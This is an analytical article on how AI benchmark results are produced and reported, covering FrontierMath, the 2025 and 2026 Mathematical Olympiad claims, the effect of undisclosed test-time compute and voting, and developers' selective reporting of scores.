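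Then OpenAI released o3-mini, with an even higher claimed score, and Matolcsi could try it himself. As far as he knew, it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem. On problems from a Hungarian contest for high-school students, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. One problem was to determine whether a grasshopper could visit every positive whole number exactly once, with jump lengths that also included every positive whole number exactly once. Five Hungarian students in eighth and ninth grade had solved it, but o3-mini consistently got even the final answer wrong.

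Matolcsi's main explanation was the format. He had helped select problems for contests that accept only numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. Many need only a standard idea and careful calculation, which suits a language model, whereas proofs usually demand more original ideas. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems had the same weakness, despite the makers' efforts. If a new model scored 60%, he wrote, he would not know until he could try it whether it had become a research-level mathematician or had improved by a single school grade.

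Glazer made the best objection, that OpenAI's high scores depended on much longer reasoning than users could get. Matolcsi had therefore tested a weaker setup than the one that scored 32%. He accepted this and added a note to his post. Glazer's reply weakens Matolcsi's evidence about the format, but it makes the score even harder for outsiders to interpret, because they could not see the problems or the system that solved them.

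OpenAI's 25% score for o3 is harder to interpret because the company did not break it down by difficulty in December. A quarter of the problems are in the easiest tier, so o3 could in principle have scored 25% by solving only those. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported 28% on the hardest tier, only slightly below its 32% overall. But when Epoch tested o3-mini at medium effort, the model did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. The published example problems were also a poor guide. Matolcsi found a faulty formula in the first one, which apparently nobody had reported in four months. The problem's author corrected it but thought that models had basically understood what the problem was asking.

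Matolcsi did accept that FrontierMath could rank models against each other. Ranking works best when one tester runs every model in the same way, so Epoch's scores of 10% for o3 and 15–19% for o4-mini are easier to compare with each other than with OpenAI's 25% for o3.

### Scores since o3

The best model in Epoch AI's April 2025 tests scored no more than about 20% on FrontierMath. By the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch, so a model first matched OpenAI's claimed 25% between four months and a year after the claim. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the top score was 94% by September 2026.

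Corrections to the benchmark may explain some of that last rise. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In June 2026, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the errors may have lowered both of o3's scores, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between them.

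Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. But by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Real mathematical research ability did follow high FrontierMath scores, although Matolcsi was right that nobody could have predicted that from the scores alone.

Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems. Its *AI in math* lists FrontierMath Erdős, a September 2026 benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open that August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Because the problems were open, a sponsor can't have the answers in advance, and the fixed budget keeps a developer from raising its score by quietly spending more on computing.

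## What did the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad claims establish?

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Both companies published the proofs for anyone to check, so this part of their claims is well supported. But they didn't say how many attempts their models had made, how much computing they had used or how they had chosen which proofs to submit. Two outside researchers built a scaffold that got solutions to the same five problems from a model already on sale, which suggests that the public already had more access to this ability than the announcements implied.

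### The contest and the 2024 silver medal

IMO contestants get three problems in each of two 4.5-hour sessions, held on consecutive days. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and graders give partial credit sparingly. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, so a lucky guess is worth much less than on FrontierMath. The problems are new each year, so they aren't in the training data of any model finished before the exam.

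The graders, called coordinators, follow a marking scheme that the organizers set for each problem before the exam, according to *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) by US team coach Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance. The 2025 cutoff for gold was 35 points, the score for five complete solutions. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that 67 of the 630 contestants won gold.

In 2024, two specialized Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean and then translate the proofs back (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others (Willison, 2025), while students get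 nine hours for all six, so the systems hadn't taken the exam under the students' conditions. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said their models had read the official problems and written proofs in ordinary language within the time limit.

### Two claims of 35 points

Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, announced the first result on X on July 19. He described the model as experimental and intended for general reasoning. OpenAI had recruited three former IMO medalists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed on every score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) cautioned that no independent party had confirmed the result.

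On July 21, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that gives Gemini more time to reason, had solved the same five problems. IMO coordinators had graded its proofs. No AI system had reached the gold-medal threshold before that week, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
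| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Graders | three former medalists engaged by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |
| Proofs | published | published |
| Time | two 4.5-hour sessions | within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | none | none, according to Willison |
| Preparation for the IMO | "very little" | extra training, a collection of solutions, general hints |
| Parallel attempts | not disclosed | used, but number not disclosed |
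| Computing and cost | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| How the final proof was chosen | not disclosed | model combines candidate solutions; details not disclosed |

OpenAI chose its own graders, which leaves some doubt about its model's exact score but little doubt that the proofs were correct. Losing a single point on any of the five proofs would have put the model below the gold cutoff, and the proofs were hard to mark. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls their style "oddly telegraphic", closer to a model's rough notes than to a finished solution. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that coordinators can grade a clean, standard proof quickly, but have to decide how serious each gap is in a messy one. An official panel might therefore have been stricter. However, Epoch AI examined the solutions and wrote that the model had solved all five problems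 without a logical gap.

Google had the better evidence for its score, though the official grading covered only the proofs. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points and said graders had found the solutions clear and precise. Google noted at the end of its announcement that this review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model". Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying the IMO couldn't validate how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped the models or whether the results were reproducible.

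In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from using channels that all the officials have endorsed. This is hard to reconcile with Dolinar's statement. Even if the grader is right, the complaint is about procedure and gives no reason to think the proofs are wrong.

### Why the time limit means little

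A time limit restricts a model much less than it restricts a student, because a company can run many copies of the model at once. A hundred copies running for 4.5 hours do 450 hours of work. Google said Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them, but it didn't say how many. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's model "thinks for hours" and that there was room to increase its test-time compute. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it had also run copies in parallel.

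The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medalist, used an imaginary team of students to illustrate how testing conditions can affect results. Their leader gives them several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in an easier format, lets them work together, steers them away from dead ends and submits only the best of their six solutions. Although the students still write every proof, a team that might not reliably win bronze under exam conditions could reliably win gold under these. Tao said he would not comment on any company's self-reported results unless it had disclosed its method before the contest.

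His objection applies most strongly to comparisons between the two models, or between a model and a student. It is weaker against the claim that the models can do this kind of mathematics at all, because most high-school students couldn't write even one complete IMO solution with several days and five friends to help them.

Outsiders also don't know exactly how much help the models had. Google had given Gemini general tips on approaching IMO problems and access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. Google didn't make clear in its announcement whether the model had only trained on this collection or could also consult it during the exam. Brown said OpenAI's model had used no tools and retrieved no documents.

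Publishing the prompts would have settled part of this question, because a few extra words can make a problem much easier. In the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one participant wanted to see the prompts and said it would be cheating if the one for problem 4 contained the number 6, which is part of the answer. Another said that, as far as they knew, the companies had posted their proofs but not their prompts.

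### The dispute over timing

OpenAI published its result at about 6 p.m. Australian time on July 19, after the closing ceremony. The volunteer grader wrote that this was less than an hour after the students received their medals.

Critics said the organizers had wanted AI companies to wait longer. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, reported that companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on July 16 and agreed to announce nothing before July 28, just over a week after the ceremony. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said his company had waited because the IMO Board had asked all AI laboratories to withhold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. He said Google now had permission to publish, a week before the date Samin gave.

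Brown gave a different account. He said OpenAI had spoken to one member of the IMO board, who asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had requested a later date. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a version of the contest that used Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and Brown said the IMO never offered it a version that allowed them.

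Both accounts could be true. OpenAI wasn't part of the official arrangement, so it may not have known what the participating companies had agreed to. Samin quoted someone involved who thought OpenAI could have joined the July 16 meeting if it had contacted the IMO in advance. Its proofs would probably then have received an official grade as well.

The volunteer grader was also unhappy with another AI company, whose employees approached graders with laptops at a dinner after the ceremony and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The grader complained that news coverage had since focused on the models rather than the students.

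### What the public got that summer

Google released a version of Deep Think to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on August 1, eleven days after announcing the gold-medal score. Willison (2025) recorded that Google's Logan Kilpatrick first described it as the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal", then corrected himself and called it a faster variation. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) says that the gold-medal model takes hours to reason about complex problems. The released version reached only bronze level on the 2025 problems in Google's internal tests. Google gave the gold-medal model to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

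TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google's Most Advanced AI Model to Date* lists the released version's score as 60.7%, or 25.5 out of 42 points. Graders give whole points, so this is probably an average of several runs. The released version scored about nine points less than the preview version, even though the problems were already public when the released version came out.

When Google announced the gold-medal score, Thang Luong, who led the project, told Axios that the model was "actually very close to the main Gemini model" people could already use. He may have been right about the underlying model, but users could not expect similar results from the main public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored only 31.6% on the same problems.

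OpenAI was clearer about the delay. Wei wrote that GPT-5 was coming soon, but the company didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Altman said "many months". Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, thought a release by the end of the year was possible. GPT-5 did not match the gold-medal score. In an outside test, it scored 38.1%, or 16 points, three short of a bronze medal.

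### How hidden was the ability?

The outside scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems as soon as they appear (*MathArena*, 2025). Its IMO test was fairly generous. Each model gave four answers per problem. For each answer, the model wrote 32 solutions and compared them in a knockout tournament, and human experts graded the winner.

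The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 13 points, the highest score among the models available at the time of the contest, which included OpenAI's o3. The models' solutions contained logical errors, incomplete arguments and invented theorems.

A gap of 22 points between public and unreleased models looks enormous, but much of it may have come from how testers ran the public ones. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, report solving five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro and no extra training. They had noticed that the model almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on its first attempt, which isn't enough for a typical IMO problem. Their scaffold spreads the work over several steps:

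1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves the solution with a new budget of tokens.
3. The same model, now instructed to act as a strict grader, lists every error and gap.
4. It can review the list and delete mistaken complaints.
5. It corrects the solution and sends it back to step 3.

The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes the grading step five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious errors. Huang and Yang turned off web search, code and all other tools.

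At first, they also gave the model hints on two problems, telling it to use induction, a method that reduces each case to a smaller one, on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. They considered these hints general, but the first gave away a good part of the solution. Problem 1 is about a set of lines that together pass through every point of a triangular grid, and asks how many of the lines can run in a direction different from all three sides of the triangle. Epoch AI explains that the key is noticing that in all but the smallest case, one of the lines must lie along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating this inductive step reduces the problem to three lines.

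Huang and Yang later removed both hints and still got complete solutions, though this took more computation. They then solved the same five problems with GPT-5 and with xAI's Grok-4.

Epoch AI pointed out in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified Huang and Yang's original Gemini result. Huang and Yang give their accuracy as 85.7%, which would be 36 points, although five complete solutions are worth 35. They say only that they ran the procedure "some number of times", so readers can't compare its cost with that of the companies' models.

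MathArena provided better evidence by testing the scaffold on a 2025 contest for university students. The contest took place after Huang and Yang published their code, so they couldn't have adapted it to the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the scaffold, enough for third place among 434 human contestants. Without it, the model scored 57.7%, which would have put it 92nd.

Epoch AI argued that the gold medals revealed little new ability because the five solved problems were too easy. It used Chen's difficulty ratings, in which 25 is medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". Chen rated the first five problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

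Problem 3, the hardest of the five, can be solved by the obvious approach of trying particular values, such as prime numbers, in the given condition. Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of tiles in a certain arrangement, which is far below the naive answer of 4,048. No language model found the correct number, and only six of the 630 students solved the problem completely. Because no problem had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50, the exam couldn't distinguish a model that struggles with anything above medium difficulty from one that can solve most hard problems.

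Epoch AI did think the models had become more reliable. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five of its solutions were complete. Wei also said that OpenAI's model recognized it had no correct solution to problem 6 and didn't submit one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, run in Huang and Yang's scaffold, instead produced a faulty proof that the answer was 4,048.

This improvement matters more than Epoch AI's title suggests, because many users can't tell a sound proof from a bad one. Traders on prediction markets had considered a gold medal in 2025 unlikely, and Brown said the result surprised even people inside OpenAI. Public models probably already had much of the mathematical ability, but needed a good scaffold and a lot of computing to use it reliably.

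The proofs can't confirm OpenAI's broader claim about its methods. Wei credited new general-purpose methods of reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and Brown said these methods made models much better at tasks whose results are hard to check. If they are right, the advance could extend well beyond mathematics. But Harmonic, a smaller company whose model writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems that summer, so a gold-level score alone is not evidence of general methods.

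### Results in programming contests

Results outside mathematics provide some evidence that the methods were general. According to Tworek, the same reinforcement learning system produced the IMO result, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and an entry that narrowly lost to a human in a programming contest, all announced that week. ChatGPT agent used an earlier version of the system and an older base model.

On September 17, 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) described this as building directly on the IMO result. According to *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming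 Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025), the model solved Problem C, an optimization task that no university team solved. At the IMO, by contrast, five students beat both companies' models with perfect scores, *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported. Subscribers again had access only to a "lightweight version" of the contest model.

### The 2026 Olympiad

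By July 2026, a gold-level score no longer distinguished unreleased models from public ones. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

The rules for AI companies were clearer in 2026 than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and the companies had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organizers had graded the solutions.

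Xiaohongshu's score was partly a pre-release result. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company's model, dots-note-3.0, was still in beta and that the company promised to release it openly "in the near future". The model was the lightest of three in its family, so Xiaohongshu presumably did not need its largest one to achieve the score.

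Outsiders could get similar scores by testing models on the problems. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported on LinkedIn that he had given them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four had scored 42. This was a private test, so it is weaker evidence than an official grade.

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, ran its own test of eight models and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the cheapest gold-level run came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, which scored 30 points for about 12 cents. The gold cutoff had fallen to 29 that year, and 30 points would have missed gold in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about $17, roughly 140 times as much. Cline published the full record and cost of every run, which OpenAI and Google had not done for their gold-medal models in 2025.

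## How much can undisclosed computing raise a score?

Extra test-time compute can raise a benchmark score by a fraction of a point to about 40 points. The gain depends on the model, the benchmark and, above all, whether anything in the test setup can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Outsiders therefore can't subtract a standard amount to correct for undisclosed computing, and need to know how the developer used it.

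The main ways a developer can use extra computing to raise a score are to let the model reason for longer, take a majority vote over many answers, have a judge pick one of many answers, or use a scaffold that makes the model revise its work.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model that reasons for longer can correct mistakes and try other approaches. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens per run, scores rose by an average of 11.7 points across six models, though the test used only 12 problems. Extra reasoning can be wasted on easy problems. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on it.

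The effect of repeated attempts follows from a short formula. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.1) and makes 32 attempts (k = 32), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9^32, or about 3%. The model will therefore find the right answer at least once about 97% of the time.

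That figure applies to one problem, but the gain on a whole benchmark depends on how the model's successes are spread across the problems. If a model that averages 10% has a 10% chance on every problem, 32 attempts would find a right answer to 97% of them. If it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, extra attempts would add nothing.

Real models fall in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each, and 56% with 250. If each attempt at every task had a 15.9% chance of success, 27 attempts per task would have been enough to solve 99% of them. Some tasks must have been far harder for the model than the average suggests.

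### Recognizing the right answer

Extra attempts raise a score this far only if something can recognize the right answer among them. A proof checker such as Lean can do this, as can a thorough set of tests for a computer program. Without such a checker, the right answer may be among 32 candidates with nothing to identify it.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much recognizing correct answers raises scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions from more than 100 disciplines. They let models submit several answers to each question. Submissions after the first added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. Even the smaller gain is generous, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right.

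A majority vote selects the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right, so it can amplify errors as well as correct answers. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 65 times independently. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 95% of the time, but if that chance is 40%, the majority will be right only about 5% of the time. Adding more votes pushes these results closer to 100% and 0%. The benchmark score therefore levels off near the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right. In *Large Language Monkeys*, majority-vote accuracy leveled off after several hundred samples, while the share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing.

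Using a checker to pick an answer can work better than a vote, but the checker's mistakes also limit the score. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that rejecting some right answers is a minor problem, since the developer can generate more, but accepting wrong ones is worse. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and its checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will accept 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so the first answer it accepts will be right only 69% of the time, however many attempts the developer allows. If the model is right just 1% of the time, that figure falls to 17%. The limit is therefore lowest on the hardest problems, where extra attempts would otherwise help most.

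*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed checker more often. It also warns that adding language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges miss the same errors.

Some tasks let the model see its score as it works, so keeping the best of many runs is legitimate. One example is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluator METR. joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the testers expected the gains to level off quickly, but that scores kept rising as they added runs.

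### Scaffolds that revise

A revising scaffold checks a model's draft answer, feeds back any errors and prompts the model for a better one. Chollet and colleagues verified one such scaffold, built by the company Poetiq. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. ARC puzzles suit this method because a program can test a proposed rule on the example grids. Each scaffold that Chollet and colleagues had seen was specific to a single domain, so a gain this large may not carry over to other work.

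Tools and extra agents can also raise a score. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives three scores that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported for Grok 4: 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% for a version that uses several agents. With tools, the two best rival models scored 26.9% and 24.9%. Grok 4 therefore roughly matched these scores without tools and was far above them with tools.

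### The o3 calculation

The preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. Since 172 is about 10^2.24, the 11.8-point gain averages about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in computing, or 1.6 points per doubling.

METR (2026) includes cost per success in its review of ways to measure ability. At ARC Prize's current price estimates, o3 cost about $35 per solved puzzle in the smaller run and $5,200 in the larger one. The larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, so each extra puzzle cost roughly $38,000, far more than either average.

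Scores at only 6 and 1,024 samples don't show how the score rose in between. It may have climbed steadily, or it may have reached 87% by 200 samples and then stayed there. If o3 used a majority vote, as Mitchell and Lambert believed, an early plateau is quite plausible. Runs with 30 and 200 samples would have helped to settle this.

The score couldn't keep rising by five points per tenfold increase for long, because another 230-fold increase would bring it to 100%. Gains shrink near the top because extra attempts can help only on problems the model still gets wrong, which tend to be the hardest. Gains also slow under the formula for repeated attempts, even when all problems are equally hard. With p = 0.1, increasing the number of attempts from one to ten raises the chance of success from 10% to 65%. Increasing it to 100 adds another 35 points, and increasing it to 1,000 adds almost nothing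 more.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord observed that when computing is plotted on a logarithmic scale, scores typically rise in a fairly straight line between about 20% and 80%. Most of o3's gain was above that range, so the same increase in computing might have added more points to a mid-range score.

Ord also pointed out that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost on ARC-AGI. Compared with o1 at its low setting, o3 used more than ten times as much computing at its cheaper setting and more than 1,000 times as much at its expensive one. The published chart therefore couldn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model. Ord thought o3 was probably better at equal cost but considered the evidence weak.

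His forecast was less accurate. He expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold drop would take five years, but Claude Opus 4.5's result on ARC-AGI-2 implied an even larger drop within a year.

### Two disputed comparisons

Developers can also mislead readers by comparing a score that used many samples with a rival's score that didn't. Google did this in December 2023, when it compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on the knowledge test MMLU with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Ultra had reasoned through each question 32 times. GPT-4's score came from OpenAI and was "5-shot", meaning the prompt contained five solved examples and the model answered once. Google labeled the two methods, but critics called the comparison unfair.

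Google's technical report on Gemini gave the missing figures, which show that each model led under one of the methods:

| Model and test | Single answer | Many samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Ultra, MMLU | 83.7% (5-shot) | 90.0% (32 samples) |
| GPT-4, MMLU | 86.4% (5-shot) | 87.3% (32 samples) |
| Grok 3, AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 93.3% (vote of 64) |
| Grok 3 mini, AIME 2025 | 82% | 90.8% (vote of 64) |
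| o3-mini, high effort, AIME 2025 | 86.6% | unknown |

Google's selection rule mattered more than the number of samples. An ordinary majority vote over 32 samples raised Ultra's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%. To reach 90.0%, Google accepted the majority answer only if enough samples agreed, and otherwise used the answer the model gave without sampling. It set the required level of agreement for each model, using questions separate from the test. The rule helps because a narrow majority is more likely to be wrong.

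The AIME scores in the table come from a similar dispute in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) presented two reasoning models that were still in training. It reported a score of 93.3% for Grok 3 on that year's AIME and disclosed that this was a majority vote over 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee objected to the comparison with o3-mini, whose 86.6% came from single attempts. With one attempt each, both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini.

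Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was copying OpenAI's approach. He was partly right, because OpenAI's o1 charts also added voting scores to single-attempt scores, as lighter sections of the bars. According to Interconnects, OpenAI had also announced a rating of 2727 for o3 on the programming-contest site Codeforces without disclosing how many samples it used. But in the o1 results, OpenAI gave both kinds of score for each of its models, so readers could compare the models on the same kind of score. xAI's comparison had no voting score for o3-mini.

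### How scores rise with tokens

By 2026, researchers were measuring scores across a range of computing budgets. The UK AI Security Institute found that each time it doubled the number of tokens in its cybersecurity tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points.

The slope varies greatly between benchmarks, however. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual token limit for each of five benchmarks with a larger one:

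| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

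HealthBench is the clearest example of a test where more tokens hardly help, since a budget about 600 times as large raised the score by only 0.3 points. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their scores were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%.

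The score also depends on how a tester divides the tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten shorter runs and counted a question as solved if any run succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than three points, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long run. Two developers could therefore report the same token total but have run quite different tests.

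The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means how long a skilled person would need to complete cybersecurity tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The gap between a developer's high-budget score and an outsider's low-budget score may therefore grow as models improve.

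*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI models predicted held-out text from the company's own code before any further training. The prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, yet the ECI and METR's capability index showed no similar acceleration. METR researchers have suggested that differences in how well models use extra tokens could also explain this mismatch.

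Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes an explanation that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed on December 5, 2026, for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. They suggest that models may differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, as well as in how well they predict text. Getting better at using tokens can raise benchmark scores even if prediction barely improves. They also think the balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so the indexes could have kept rising steadily even though prediction error did not change steadily.

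This hypothesis comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its papers, but other evidence fits it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote the day before that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved models' results on measures such as the ECI while barely changing their prediction error. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models they tested on FrontierMath stopped benefiting from extra tokens sooner than most of the newer ones. If the hypothesis is right, outsiders can't use the slope they measured for one model to correct another model's score.

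### What a reader needs to know

In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI's Brown called for charts of performance against computing instead of single scores. METR notes that in May 2026 OpenAI charted its model's chance of solving a famous geometry problem against the computing used. When a developer publishes only one score, readers need at least five details to interpret it. The table gives what ARC Prize published on each for o3's semi-private ARC-AGI runs.

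| Detail | Why it matters | o3 preview on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per question | separates single-attempt ability from the effect of repetition | 6 or 1,024 |
| Selection rule | shows whether the system had to find its own best answer | unknown |
| Tokens or cost | allows comparison with other models at a similar budget | 33.5 million or 5.7 billion tokens |
| Tools | shows what the model could run, look up or check | unknown |
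| Time | shows how long a user would wait | 1.3 or 13.8 minutes per puzzle |

Reporting how long a run took can't replace reporting how many tokens it used. The larger o3 run used 172 times as much computing as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long per puzzle, presumably because many attempts ran in parallel. OpenAI gave none of the five details for o3's 25% on FrontierMath.

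## How does selective reporting distort what outsiders see?

A developer can mislead readers without misstating any numbers, because readers see only the results it chose to publish. Keeping the best of several noisy scores typically adds a few points. Leaving out whole models, or benchmarks where a model scored poorly, can mislead readers much more, but outsiders can rarely measure this because they don't have the missing results. Researchers have found large gaps in what developers report, but only mixed evidence that the published scores are too high.

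### Five choices before publication

Before a model's release, its developer chooses which checkpoint to test, which runs to count, which benchmarks to report, which other models to show for comparison, and whether to announce any results at all. Outsiders can later learn much more about some of these choices than others.

| Choice | What outsiders can see afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | The released version, if there is one, but almost never the rejected checkpoints |
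| Run | Only what the developer discloses, though a retest of the same model can expose a lucky run |
| Benchmarks | Which scores are missing, but not whether the developer ran those tests |
| Comparison models | Everything, as soon as the developer publishes |
| Whether to announce | Nothing, unless someone leaks the result or the developer reveals it later |

A developer can choose a different checkpoint for each benchmark, so that no single model achieved all the reported scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, on Llama 4, a model family Meta released in 2025. He said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

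Selective reporting can include leaving some attempts out of a score. OpenAI gave o1 five tries at each programming problem in SWE-bench Verified and averaged the success rate over only the tries that produced a patch (a proposed change to the code). If three tries produced patches and two of those worked, o1 received two-thirds of a point instead of two-fifths. If no try produced a patch, it received zero. OpenAI explained this rule in o1's system card, the testing report that accompanies a model, so readers could allow for it.

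The choice of whether to announce a result leaves the least evidence of any reporting choice. If a developer tests ten models on an exam and announces only the one that passed, outsiders never hear about the other nine. Outsiders also can't tell how many problems went unsolved if a developer announces a batch of solved mathematics problems without saying how many it attempted. But an unannounced score isn't necessarily bad, since developers can have other reasons for not announcing it.

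### The arithmetic of keeping the best

Suppose a developer has ten equally good checkpoints, each with a true score of 70%. Random error moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high. The developer should therefore expect the top-scoring checkpoint to score about 73.1%, although it is no better than the others.

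The inflation grows slowly with the number of checkpoints:

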